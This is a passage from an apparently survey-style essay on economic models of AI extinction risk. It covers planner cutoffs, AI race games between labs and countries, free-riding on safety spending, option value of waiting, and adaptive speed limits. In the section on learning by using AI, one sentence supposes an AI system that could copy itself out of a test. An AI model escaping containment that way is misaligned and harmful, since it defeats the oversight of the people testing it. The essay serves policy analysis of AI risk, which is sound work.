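A third outcome can also change which safety policies look attractive. Suppose a government could reduce the extinction risk from 5% to 3% by putting all advanced AI under a single authority, but this would raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 10%. A planner who counts only extinction would approve. But if tyranny is half as good as a future without AI, the policy lowers expected welfare from 323 to 321.

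### When the economy grows and most people lose

Lashkari's other worries, unemployment and concentrated wealth, are about who benefits from AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a population made up of AI owners and a household that represents everyone else. In this model, ordinary households have good reason to block AI that would make the economy larger.

The household starts with 70% of all consumption. Each year there is a 1% chance of a singularity, which makes the economy 50% larger if it does not cause extinction. The household then has a 70% chance of ending up with all of this larger economy, which would more than double its consumption, and a 30% chance of its share falling by half, which would cut its consumption by 25%. On average, its consumption would rise by more than 70%.

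People normally deal with a risk like this by buying insurance or sharing ownership. The household in the model can buy publicly traded shares in AI companies, which would rise in value if AI displaced the household. But it cannot protect itself fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the valuable stock privately, and some of the companies that will eventually profit do not exist yet. If it could, it would consume 50% more whatever happened, and would welcome the singularity.

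Without that protection, the household prefers to block AI, even though this permanently reduces its consumption by 1%. Economists would call AI development efficient here, meaning that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The household objects because nobody has to pay the compensation.

This result depends on the household being very cautious. The example sets γ at 10, while Jones uses values no higher than 3. If the household faced the gamble only once, with no risk of extinction and no cost of blocking AI, it would refuse only if γ were above about 5.

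The result is more robust for a larger singularity. Chen also considers one that makes the economy ten times as large but, if things go badly, cuts the household's share by 95%, halving its consumption. With the same 70–30 odds, the household would refuse that gamble at any γ above about 2.7. Fairly ordinary caution could therefore lead most people to reject a tenfold increase in total output.

AI agents wrote all of Chen's paper except the preface and most of an appendix. Chen warns in the preface that the claim about blocking AI is wrong as stated and holds only if extinction is excluded. The equations lack the constant that Jones adds to utility, so in the model dying out would be better than any life. The argument about insurance doesn't depend on extinction, so the correction doesn't affect it, but the paper can't be used to weigh displacement against extinction.

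Taxing the owners could solve the household's problem. In the tenfold case, a 30% tax on their consumption would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the revenue. This works only while a government is able and willing to tax the people who control AI, which a coup or gradual disempowerment would prevent. It is therefore difficult to treat economic inequality and political power as separate outcomes.

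### Who is the representative person?

Jones's model cannot represent a conflict between owners and everyone else, because it treats the whole population as a single representative person with average consumption. Economists often make this simplification, and it does little harm when incomes rise roughly together, but it is much riskier with a technology that could replace most workers.

If a singularity gives infinite consumption to 1% of people and leaves everyone else as they would have been without AI, average consumption becomes infinite. A planner who looks only at the average will still accept a 7.1% risk of extinction. But if the planner calculates each person's utility separately, only 1% of the population gains anything. Total welfare then rises from 325 to 325.25, and the highest extinction risk the planner will accept falls to less than 0.1%.

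If the other 99% also lost 1% of their consumption, the gain would disappear. The curvature of utility alone produces this result, even if the planner does not value equality for its own sake.

Chen's division of the population into two groups is an improvement, but the household is still a single representative person for everyone who does not own private AI capital, from retired people with large pensions to workers with no savings. The workers have the most to lose if AI takes their jobs, and they have no shares to offset the loss.

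### Refusing AI is not safe either

The missing outcomes discussed so far would make AI look worse if the models included them. But Jones also assumes that rejecting AI leads to steady growth with no risk of disaster, which makes rejecting it look too attractive.

Growiec and Prettner report two estimates of the chance that humanity dies out, or nearly does, from any cause by 2100. Forecasters on Metaculus put it at 5% in March 2026, including about 3 percentage points from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated about 17% in 2020, including 10 points from AI. That leaves about 2% or 7% for other causes, such as engineered pandemics. If AI would remove all of this non-AI risk and refusing AI would remove none of it, the cutoff would rise from 7.1% to 9% on the Metaculus figures and to 13% on Ord's.

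These corrections are generous, since AI might not eliminate the other threats and could make pandemics easier to engineer. Thompson cites a model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner that gives a more general reason to think faster progress could be safer. New technology brings dangers, but it also brings forward the means of protecting against them, so moving quickly can shorten the most dangerous period. According to Growiec and Prettner, survival in that model requires society to give up consuming a growing share of its output to reduce the risk. The argument is therefore less reassuring if people are unwilling to make that sacrifice.

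Preventing AI could cause political harm too. A ban might need extensive surveillance, and whoever enforced it could abuse that power. If refusing AI carried a 5% chance of a tyranny half as good as the future would otherwise be, and adopting AI carried no such chance, the cutoff would rise to 9.5%. If both choices carried the same 5% chance, the cutoff would be 6.8%, close to where it started. The cutoff therefore depends on how much more likely AI makes each bad outcome, and estimating that requires considering the dangers of refusing AI as well as those of adopting it.

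### Can economists add the missing outcomes?

A modeller can reply that nothing in the method limits it to two outcomes. Adding a third to Jones's model took one extra term, and economists could add a tenth in the same way. Growiec and Prettner go some way towards this by allowing for AI that is aligned at first and fails later. They describe five ways in which it could go wrong:

- The AI pursues a goal in which human survival plays no part.
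- It provides some of what people need but omits something essential, such as fresh water.
- It provides something that people seem to want but that kills them, such as a new addictive drug.
- It causes growth with side effects that build up over time, including pollution, the risk of war, and the loss of social ties and purpose.
- It stops working after people have become unable to live without it.

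Several of these outcomes could leave people alive. After a breakdown, for example, survivors might have to rebuild with primitive technology. But the calculations do not include survivors' lives. Growiec and Prettner count permanent disempowerment as part of p(doom), along with extinction, and give both a utility of zero. The cases they calculate differ in when welfare stops, not in what life is like for people who survive.

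The timing of extinction makes a large difference. With the model's preferred parameter values, the planner refuses a risk of immediate extinction above 0.28%, but would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after an AI takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date makes up about 0.28% of the total value of the future. The model therefore accounts for when people die, but it cannot represent a long life under a tyrant.

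Allowing only these two outcomes also excludes fates worse than death. Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption never falls below subsistence, which keeps utility from becoming negative. They need this assumption because they set the utility of death to zero. If life after a takeover could have negative utility, the planner would prefer an earlier extinction because it would raise total welfare. Someone who believes that some futures are worse than extinction has to accept this implication in at least some cases, but it would make a model's results much harder to present to a government.

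The models also leave out how consumption is distributed. Growiec and Prettner give a general formula with a parameter for how strongly the planner dislikes inequality. At one extreme the planner cares only about total consumption, and at the other only about the worst-off person. They set this parameter aside when they calculate their results, and acknowledge that doing so probably understates the harm a misaligned AI could do.

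These omissions have a practical reason. Every additional outcome needs a probability and a value, and there is little evidence for either. Jones's two-outcome model leaves readers with one question about the future, which is whether the risk of extinction is above or below 7.1%. With a third outcome, the cutoff becomes

δ* = 7.1% − t × (1 − B/U_AI)

where t is the probability of the bad outcome. Readers now need an opinion about t and B before they can use the cutoff. If t is 1% and the outcome is half as good as a future without AI, the cutoff is 6.6%. If t is 10% and the outcome is worth nothing, no extinction risk is acceptable. Forecasters could disagree by that much about t as easily as they do about extinction.

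Valuing the outcome is at least as hard. Jones's utility curve already gives the wrong value for life in poverty, and it leaves out freedom, so a prisoner with a generous allowance would score higher than a free person with a modest income. Economists could ask people how many years of life they would give up to avoid living under a dictatorship, as they do for illnesses. But respondents would think of the dictatorships they know about, all of which people could hope to outlive, escape or overthrow.

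## Is there a single decision-maker who could follow the models' advice?

If Jones's social planner refuses AI, nobody builds it, but no real decision-maker has that power. Several companies in more than one country are racing to develop advanced AI, and each can stop only its own work.

Some critics say that the models' advice to a single planner is useless because nobody can carry it out. Others say that it is wrong for anyone who tries to act on it alone, because the danger a company or country faces depends on what its rivals do, and its own restraint may change what they do.

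In Jones's singularity case, the best choice for one country can be far from the planner's. At γ = 2, total welfare is 325 without AI and 350 if AI succeeds, so the planner would adopt AI only if δ, the risk that it kills everyone, is below 7.1%. Suppose instead that one country decides alone and cares only about its own people. If it refuses AI, another country may adopt it anyway, and the first country would then face the same risk but get only ordinary growth. If q is the chance that another country adopts AI, refusing is worth 325 × (1 − qδ) and adopting is worth 350 × (1 − δ).

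| Chance that another country adopts AI anyway | Largest risk at which this country gains by adopting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 100% | Any risk |

Every country can reason the same way. If the risk is 10% and each country is sure that the others will adopt AI, they all adopt it, and expected welfare is 315, compared with 325 if they had all refused. The planner is right about what would be best for everyone, but a government that applied the 7.1% cutoff on its own could give up the growth and still face most of the danger.

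### Who pays for safety?

Jones's spending model has a similar gap. Chevalier points out that Jones does not say who would spend the money. She suggests that the natural extension is for each government to spend on behalf of its own citizens in proportion to its GDP. But governments have less reason to do this than they had to spend on Covid-19. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Research that stops an AI from killing everyone protects people in every country, so a government can benefit while leaving others to pay, which economists call free-riding.

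Under Jones's spending rule, with his low parameter values, a single planner spends 1.8% of income on safety. Suppose instead that the world consisted of four equal countries, each concerned only with its own citizens. If one country raised its spending by 1%, world spending would rise by only 0.25%, so each country's money would be a quarter as effective as the planner's, and each would spend 0.45% of income.

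Free-riding already affects asteroid defence, to which most countries contribute almost nothing. Chevalier expects it to be worse for AI, because countries can profit from developing AI, whereas none can profit from increasing the risk of an asteroid impact. If the United States slowed its AI development, countries with more to gain from extra income might respond by taking more risk, which would undo part of the reduction in risk.

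### What a race does to Jones's answer

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of disaster. A team that is far ahead can be careful and still win, but closely matched teams cut back on safety to stay in front, especially if losing would be very bad for them.

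*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adds this race to Jones's first model. Two teams each choose how many years to use AI, with Jones's figures of 10% growth and 1% annual existential risk. One team has a head start equal to 1.8 years of use. The loser is assumed to end up with 70% of the winner's consumption, a guess based loosely on Japan, whose GDP per person had reached 77% of the American level by 1980.

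To overtake, the follower must use AI for 1.8 years longer than the leader, which adds a risk of about 1.8% for everyone. The leader can prevent this only by using AI for so long that the follower no longer wants to overtake. That point eventually comes because, under Jones's utility function, people become more cautious as they get richer.

Currie calculates that under log utility the leader uses AI for 139 years, compared with the planner's 40. The calculation leaves out the extra growth that the follower would get from using AI for longer. Including it makes the race much worse:

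| | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction | Expected utility (6 without AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, log utility | 40 | 33% | 6.7 |
| Race, log utility | 239 | 91% | 2.7 |
| Planner, γ = 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 6.1 |
| Race, γ = 2 | 16 | 15% | 5.8 |

The planner improves on a world without AI in both cases, while the race leaves people worse off than they would have been without AI. A large enough lead would allow the leading team to stop where the planner would. Currie puts the necessary lead at 3.6 years of use under log utility, but it is about 29 years once the follower's extra growth is included. Nobody knows how to translate either figure into a real lead between two AI companies, so the exact numbers mean little. The results still show that a technology can pass Jones's test and make people worse off if rivals develop it.

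### Racing for a prize that is not worth winning

Companies may keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" (the model's term).

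If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does so if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

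Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Two players can deploy AGI, and the first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π, the AGI is safe, and the first player wins a prize worth V while the other wins nothing. Otherwise, a catastrophe occurs and each player loses D.

How large the prize has to be depends on what the player compares deployment with. The figures here use I = 1, D = 10 and π = 0.9:

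| Comparison | Prize must be at least | With these figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy, or let the rival deploy | I/π | 1.1 |
| Deploy, or have nobody deploy, counting only one's own losses | (I + (1 − π)D)/π | 2.2 |
| Deploy, or have nobody deploy, counting both players' losses | (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π | 3.3 |

A planner who cared about both players would deploy only for a prize of at least 3.3. A firm without a rival would deploy at 2.2, because it ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other player. Two racing firms deploy at 1.1. Tan calls the range from 1.1 to 2.2 the "suicide region", because a firm there expects to lose by deploying and does so only to stop its rival from deploying first. Racing firms therefore deploy for prizes between 1.1 and 3.3, where the planner would wait.

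The size of the catastrophe, D, does not appear in the racing firms' formula. Each firm expects to face the same danger whoever deploys, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. Doubling D to 20 raises the planner's threshold from 3.3 to 5.6 but leaves the racing threshold at 1.1. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

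The danger of catastrophe can encourage deployment if each firm considers itself more careful than its rival. Suppose a firm thinks its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has only an 80% chance. Deploying first then lowers the expected loss from catastrophe by 1, which equals the cost of deployment, so the firm would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first.

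Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the firm does not. If there were an even chance that the rival would also hold back, the racing threshold would rise from 1.1 to 1.7, and a larger catastrophe would raise it further. Tan defends the assumption by treating the race as already under way. He acknowledges a RAND study of an earlier stage, when the players are still deciding whether to race. Cooperation can be stable at that stage if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

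### Can one company's restraint slow down the others?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give firms more room to cooperate than Tan does. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and each can see the other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

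Whether the firms race depends on the size of the danger relative to the profits from getting ahead. Suppose that a firm developing AI at full speed raises its profits by 20% a year if its rival stands still and by 5% if its rival keeps up, that safety research advances half as fast as AI can, and that the hazard is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Below a hazard of 2.5% a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. Above 10% a year, racing at full speed whatever the other does is no longer a stable outcome. Between those figures, the firms might race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

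A larger danger can restrain a race in Fudenberg and Koh's model, contrary to Tan's result, because a firm can slow down and see its rival slow down too. Tan's firms can only go first or let the other go first. The danger must be large, though, because firms still race at both of Jones's annual hazards, 1% and 2%, even though his log-utility planner would refuse to use AI at all at 2%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count a disaster only as a loss of their own profits, and note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about other people's losses.

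Secrecy makes cooperation harder. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a company could race ahead for months before its rivals noticed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Tan is less confident about openness, because a firm that discovers its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own first.

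Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company could achieve alone, using a model in which three AI labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When the labs race, they spend half their computing power this way, go from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

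If a single lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a published scenario and chose other values to fit them, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

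If one lab slows down, the others may not follow. In Gan's model of three labs, when one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can credibly commit to greater caution, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Chevalier's worry that restraint in one place will lead to more risk elsewhere is therefore reasonable, but it does not hold in every kind of race.

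### Is the planner still useful as a benchmark?

Economists have a good reply to the complaint that no planner exists, which is that the planner was never meant to describe anyone real. We can't call a race too fast without some idea of the right speed, and a planner model provides one. Currie needs Jones's 40 years as a comparison to show how much harm rivalry does, and Tan needs the planner's threshold of 3.3 to show that the racing firms deploy too soon.

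The benchmark can also help in designing remedies. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize would raise the racing threshold from 1.1 to exactly 3.3, so firms acting in their own interest would wait as long as the planner would. A penalty on the firm whose AGI fails would have the same effect if it were twice what the catastrophe would cost each player. Tan wants firms to put up this money before deploying, but concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe. Sharing the prize therefore looks more practical, though it would need a treaty that the winner could not later ignore.

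But this reply does not justify advising one government to use the planner's cutoff, because that government cannot make all the choices the planner makes. It also fails when the benchmark leaves out most of the people affected. Tan's planner counts only the losses of two players, and Gan's common rule maximises the combined payoff of three labs. A race could be efficient by either standard and still be far too dangerous for everyone else.

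The probability of extinction also depends on who is developing AI, but Jones treats the one-time risk as a property of the technology. Suppose every catastrophe in Gan's model meant extinction. With Jones's cutoff of 7.1%, the planner would refuse AI developed at the racing labs' speed, which carries a 75% risk, but accept the same AI developed under the common rule, which carries a 6% risk. Forecasters are presumably estimating the risk from the race they see around them. Their estimates are wrong for a planner who could also control the speed of development, but may be about right for a government that can't.

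A partial move towards the planner's solution can make things worse. A planner who wanted less risk might restrict the computing power available to AI companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the chance of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because companies can spend more on safety without falling behind. Restricting computing power in such a market could therefore increase the danger.

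They also find, unexpectedly, that a government project that put safety ahead of speed could improve matters in some circumstances, even though another competitor would normally make the race worse. The project could help by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. Jones's models cannot show whether such a project is worthwhile, because they contain no private firms for it to influence.

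### Did anything like a planner appear in 2026?

In 2026, people in the AI industry began to ask for some of the coordination that the models assume. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced support.

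Companies' calls for regulation fit the race models well. A company that would lose by slowing down alone may still prefer a rule that slows everyone. Bueno de Mesquita made this point to UChicago Harris, where he is dean, and added that support for regulation may not be purely public-spirited. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead. The models can't be used to tell which motive a company has, because either would lead it to ask for the same regulation. Having fewer competitors would make the race safer in his model, but it would also benefit the companies that remained.

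On 29 September the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Even then, each company would still be free to choose its own speed.

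Gan tests what better safety practices could achieve without a common rule on speed. If all three labs raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4%. The model probably overstates how much the labs would speed up, because its labs lose nothing by taking computing power away from their customers, while real companies need the revenue.

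The companies would have trouble agreeing on a speed limit themselves. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products may break competition law, and even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the law should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. Any agreement would also need monitoring, since a lab that secretly sped up while the others complied would improve its chance of winning.

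A binding American rule would still not cover other countries. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between companies. If so, the two governments could restrain each other without a higher authority, but only if both considered the danger large enough and could see what the other was doing.

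As of the end of September 2026, no person or institution could carry out a decision like the one Jones's planner makes. But a weak rule that binds every developer may reduce the risk more than strict restraint by one developer. In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed advanced AI by no more than a year would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, while a single lab that cut its research almost to nothing would lower it only to 57%.

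## What do one-time decisions miss about learning and waiting?

In Jones's one-time gamble, the planner adopts AI today or does without it forever. The planner cannot wait five years, run more tests and then choose. In his first model, the planner decides at the start how long to use AI, so new evidence can never change the plan. Lashkari describes this framework as static and points out that, in reality, adoption and information about the likelihood of disaster develop together over time.

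### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. Society can still develop a preserved area later, but it cannot restore one that it has destroyed. If people will know more later, developing the area now loses the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher show that even a planner who is neutral about risk should subtract this loss from the expected benefits of development. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

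The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that planners who treat the average of an uncertain quantity as if it were certain choose the irreversible option too often. Jones's planner does this. For example, if the risk of extinction might be 1% or 11%, the planner calculates with 6%.

### Pricing a delay with Jones's numbers

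If those two risks are equally likely, the average risk is 6%. With total welfare without AI set to 1, successful AI is worth 350/325, or 1.077, in Jones's singularity case with γ = 2. The average risk is below the 7.1% cutoff, so the planner adopts AI and gets an expected welfare of 0.94 × 1.077 = 1.012.

Now suppose research could show which risk is the true one. If it is 1%, the planner adopts AI and gets 0.99 × 1.077 = 1.066. If it is 11%, the planner refuses and gets 1. The average is 1.033, before subtracting the welfare lost to delay. Waiting is therefore better unless the delay reduces welfare by more than 2.1% of baseline.

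Jones gives the numbers needed to convert that percentage into years of delay. While people wait, their consumption grows at 2% a year instead of becoming infinite. A one-year delay lowers welfare by about 0.14% of the baseline, and the loss reaches 2.1% only after about 22 years. The loss is small because, at γ = 2, ordinary growth already provides most of what a singularity would.

| Two equally likely risks | Welfare if the planner adopts now | Welfare after learning, before the cost of delay | Longest wait worth making |
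|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 7% | 1.012 | 1.012 | None |
| 3% or 9% | 1.012 | 1.022 | 10 years |
| 1% or 11% | 1.012 | 1.033 | 22 years |
| 0% or 12% | 1.012 | 1.038 | 28 years |

The average risk is 6% in every row, so Jones's rule gives the same decision for each. The value of waiting comes from the spread between the two possible risks. In the first row both risks are below the cutoff, so the planner would adopt AI whatever the research found, and there is no point in doing the research first. The same is true of 1% and 11% if AI would also halve the death rate, because the cutoff is then 30%.

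Real research would not give a perfect answer. If a test is right 80% of the time, a planner who starts out unsure between 1% and 11% ends up at either 3% or 9%, as in the second row, so the test is worth a wait of about 10 years. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad result the planner's estimate would be 7%, just below the cutoff.

Option value also counts against refusing AI permanently. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 15%, the average is 8% and Jones's planner refuses AI forever. Waiting to learn which risk is correct would again give 1.033, before subtracting losses from delay, compared with 1 for refusing. A real government could later reverse a refusal, so its refusal is closer to waiting than to the permanent refusal in the model.

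### Learning while time passes

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) spread the decision over many sectors of the economy and over time. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back and go on causing damage every year.

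In their numerical example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. They got this figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for less extreme harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear, so each year without one makes people more confident that the technology is safe. The believed chance of disaster falls to 8.4% after 20 years without one and to 3.3% after 40.

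With equal starting quality for the two technologies, a sector should switch once

n − o > μ × λ × η × [o/(ρ − g_o) + (D − 1) × n/(ρ − g_n)]

Here n and o are what the sector would produce this year with the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive (5%), and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back (50%). The bracket is the loss to a sector that gets stuck. That sector gives up the old technology's output and suffers damage of D times the new technology's output, but it keeps the new technology's output. The discount rate is ρ, and g_o and g_n are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

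Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch to the new technology first, and the others follow as confidence grows. The last sector should switch after about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, but after almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%.

Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because the damage is proportional to the technology's output and so grows at the same rate. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows at 2.6% a year has a present value of 71 times its first year's amount. If it grows at 3.8%, the multiple is 500. The benefits of safe technology also become larger, but they last indefinitely, so delaying them for a few years makes little difference to their total value.

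The example depends heavily on a discount rate only slightly above 3.8%. At 5%, with everything else unchanged, the switching rule gives full adoption after about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 years for the faster one. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth slows adoption after some point, but that point may come too late to matter. They also find that the result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

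The result also does not carry over easily to extinction. AI that produces twice as much disinformation may do twice as much damage, but the loss from extinction does not double when AI is twice as productive. In Jones's model, people stand to lose the future they would have had without AI. That loss does not depend on how fast AI grows, and faster growth raises the cutoff. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for adopting gradually holds up better, because it assumes only that some mistakes are permanent and that people will learn more.

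### Learning by using AI

In their model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses AI or none does. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning". Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice can reverse if people have to use AI to discover its harms. Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

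His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from not at all to fully. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this before the second period equals the share adopted, so half adoption gives a 50% chance. In the second period, the planner chooses again.

The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period, assuming a benefit of 1 for each unit of adoption, damage of 4 if AI is harmful, and a weight of 0.9 on the second period.

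| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 27% | None | All | 45% |
| 35% | None | All | None |

If adoption is reversible, the planner adopts AI fully at up to a 39% chance of harm, compared with 25% if there is nothing to learn. (The 39% uses the plus sign that the derivation gives, where the formula in Gans's 2024 draft has a minus.) Someone who expects AI to do more harm than good on average should still try it, because they can stop if it goes badly and continue if it goes well. If adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning makes an optimist more careful, but it can still persuade a mild pessimist to adopt some AI as an experiment.

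Gans considers harms like those of earlier information technology, and he associates catastrophic risk with a future artificial general intelligence. His argument works for harms that people can survive and correct. Extinction is worse than the irreversible case in his model, because it would leave nobody to use what was learned in the first period. In the irreversible case, the planner can't reduce the share of AI it has adopted, but it can avoid adopting more.

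But even a planner worried about extinction might accept a small trial. If a limited deployment would show the earlier planner whether the risk is 1% or 11%, and would delay adoption very little, it is worth running as long as its own risk of extinction is below about 2%. At 3%, the planner would do better to adopt AI straight away. Whether a trial would be that much safer than full deployment depends on how the system could cause harm. Trying an AI tutor in ten schools limits the damage to those schools, but a system that could copy itself out of a test might be as dangerous in one laboratory as in full deployment.

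### A speed limit that responds to evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back down. The firm may learn both from each increase and from waiting at its current scale. It gains more from success or suffers less from harm than a regulator who represents society, so it is more willing to take risks. It may also know things that the regulator does not.

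They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control, accounting for the value of learning more before each step, and makes that the limit. Because the technology is irreversible, the limit never falls, but bad news can stop it from rising. The firm pays no tax or penalty as long as it stays below the limit.

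If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If it goes slower, it presumably has evidence of danger or expects to learn something worth waiting for. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason that persuades the firm to slow down should persuade society too. The regulator can therefore do no worse than if it had controlled the technology directly, whatever the firm knows. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reaches a similar result for quotas that tighten or loosen as the regulator learns.

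The speed limit also solves a credibility problem. A regulator might announce a strict rule and then lose the will to enforce it once the technology has advanced. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace.

This guarantee protects the regulator against ignorance about the firm but not about AI. To set the first limit, the regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be dangerous and judge how bad that would be. A regulator who agreed with the median superforecaster would start with a higher limit than one who agreed with the median AI expert. Still, an error in the first limit does less harm than an error in a permanent decision, as long as evidence arrives before the technology reaches a dangerous level.

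### Waiting for AI to become safer

Waiting can help the planner learn how large the risk is. It might also reduce the risk, if people use the time to make AI safer. In the conclusion to *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones says his analysis leaves this out. He writes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered, and that calculations like his apply once it cannot be lowered any further.

A planner who ignores that condition can lose most of AI's benefits. Suppose adopting AI today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and safety research lowers the risk by about 20% a year. Since 10% is above the 7.1% cutoff, Jones's rule is to refuse AI forever. With his other numbers unchanged, the best policy is to wait about 11 years, until the risk is close to 1%, and then adopt. Expected welfare would be 4% higher than under permanent refusal. None of this gain comes from learning, because the example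 has no uncertainty about the risk.

Houlden adds pauses of this kind to Jones's first model. He also lets the economy grow at 2% a year when AI is switched off, which in one case shortens the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15. He then considers an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% annual hazard, and supposes that a six-month pause beforehand lowers the hazard to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause reduces welfare because people wait longer for the growth. It helps only when the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9%. The gains reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while the losses are around 0.4%.

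Low curvature favours a pause here, even though it makes the planner less cautious in Jones's model. A planner with low curvature wants to run AI for many years, and so benefits from a lower annual hazard for longer than a planner with high curvature, who would soon switch AI off anyway.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, assuming that the hazard falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In his original table, the best pause was 5 or 13 years in some cases and zero in many others. In August 2025 he added a note saying that the code had mistakenly found local optima, plans that were better than slightly different ones, instead of the best plan overall. No pause can be better than a short pause but worse than a long one. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

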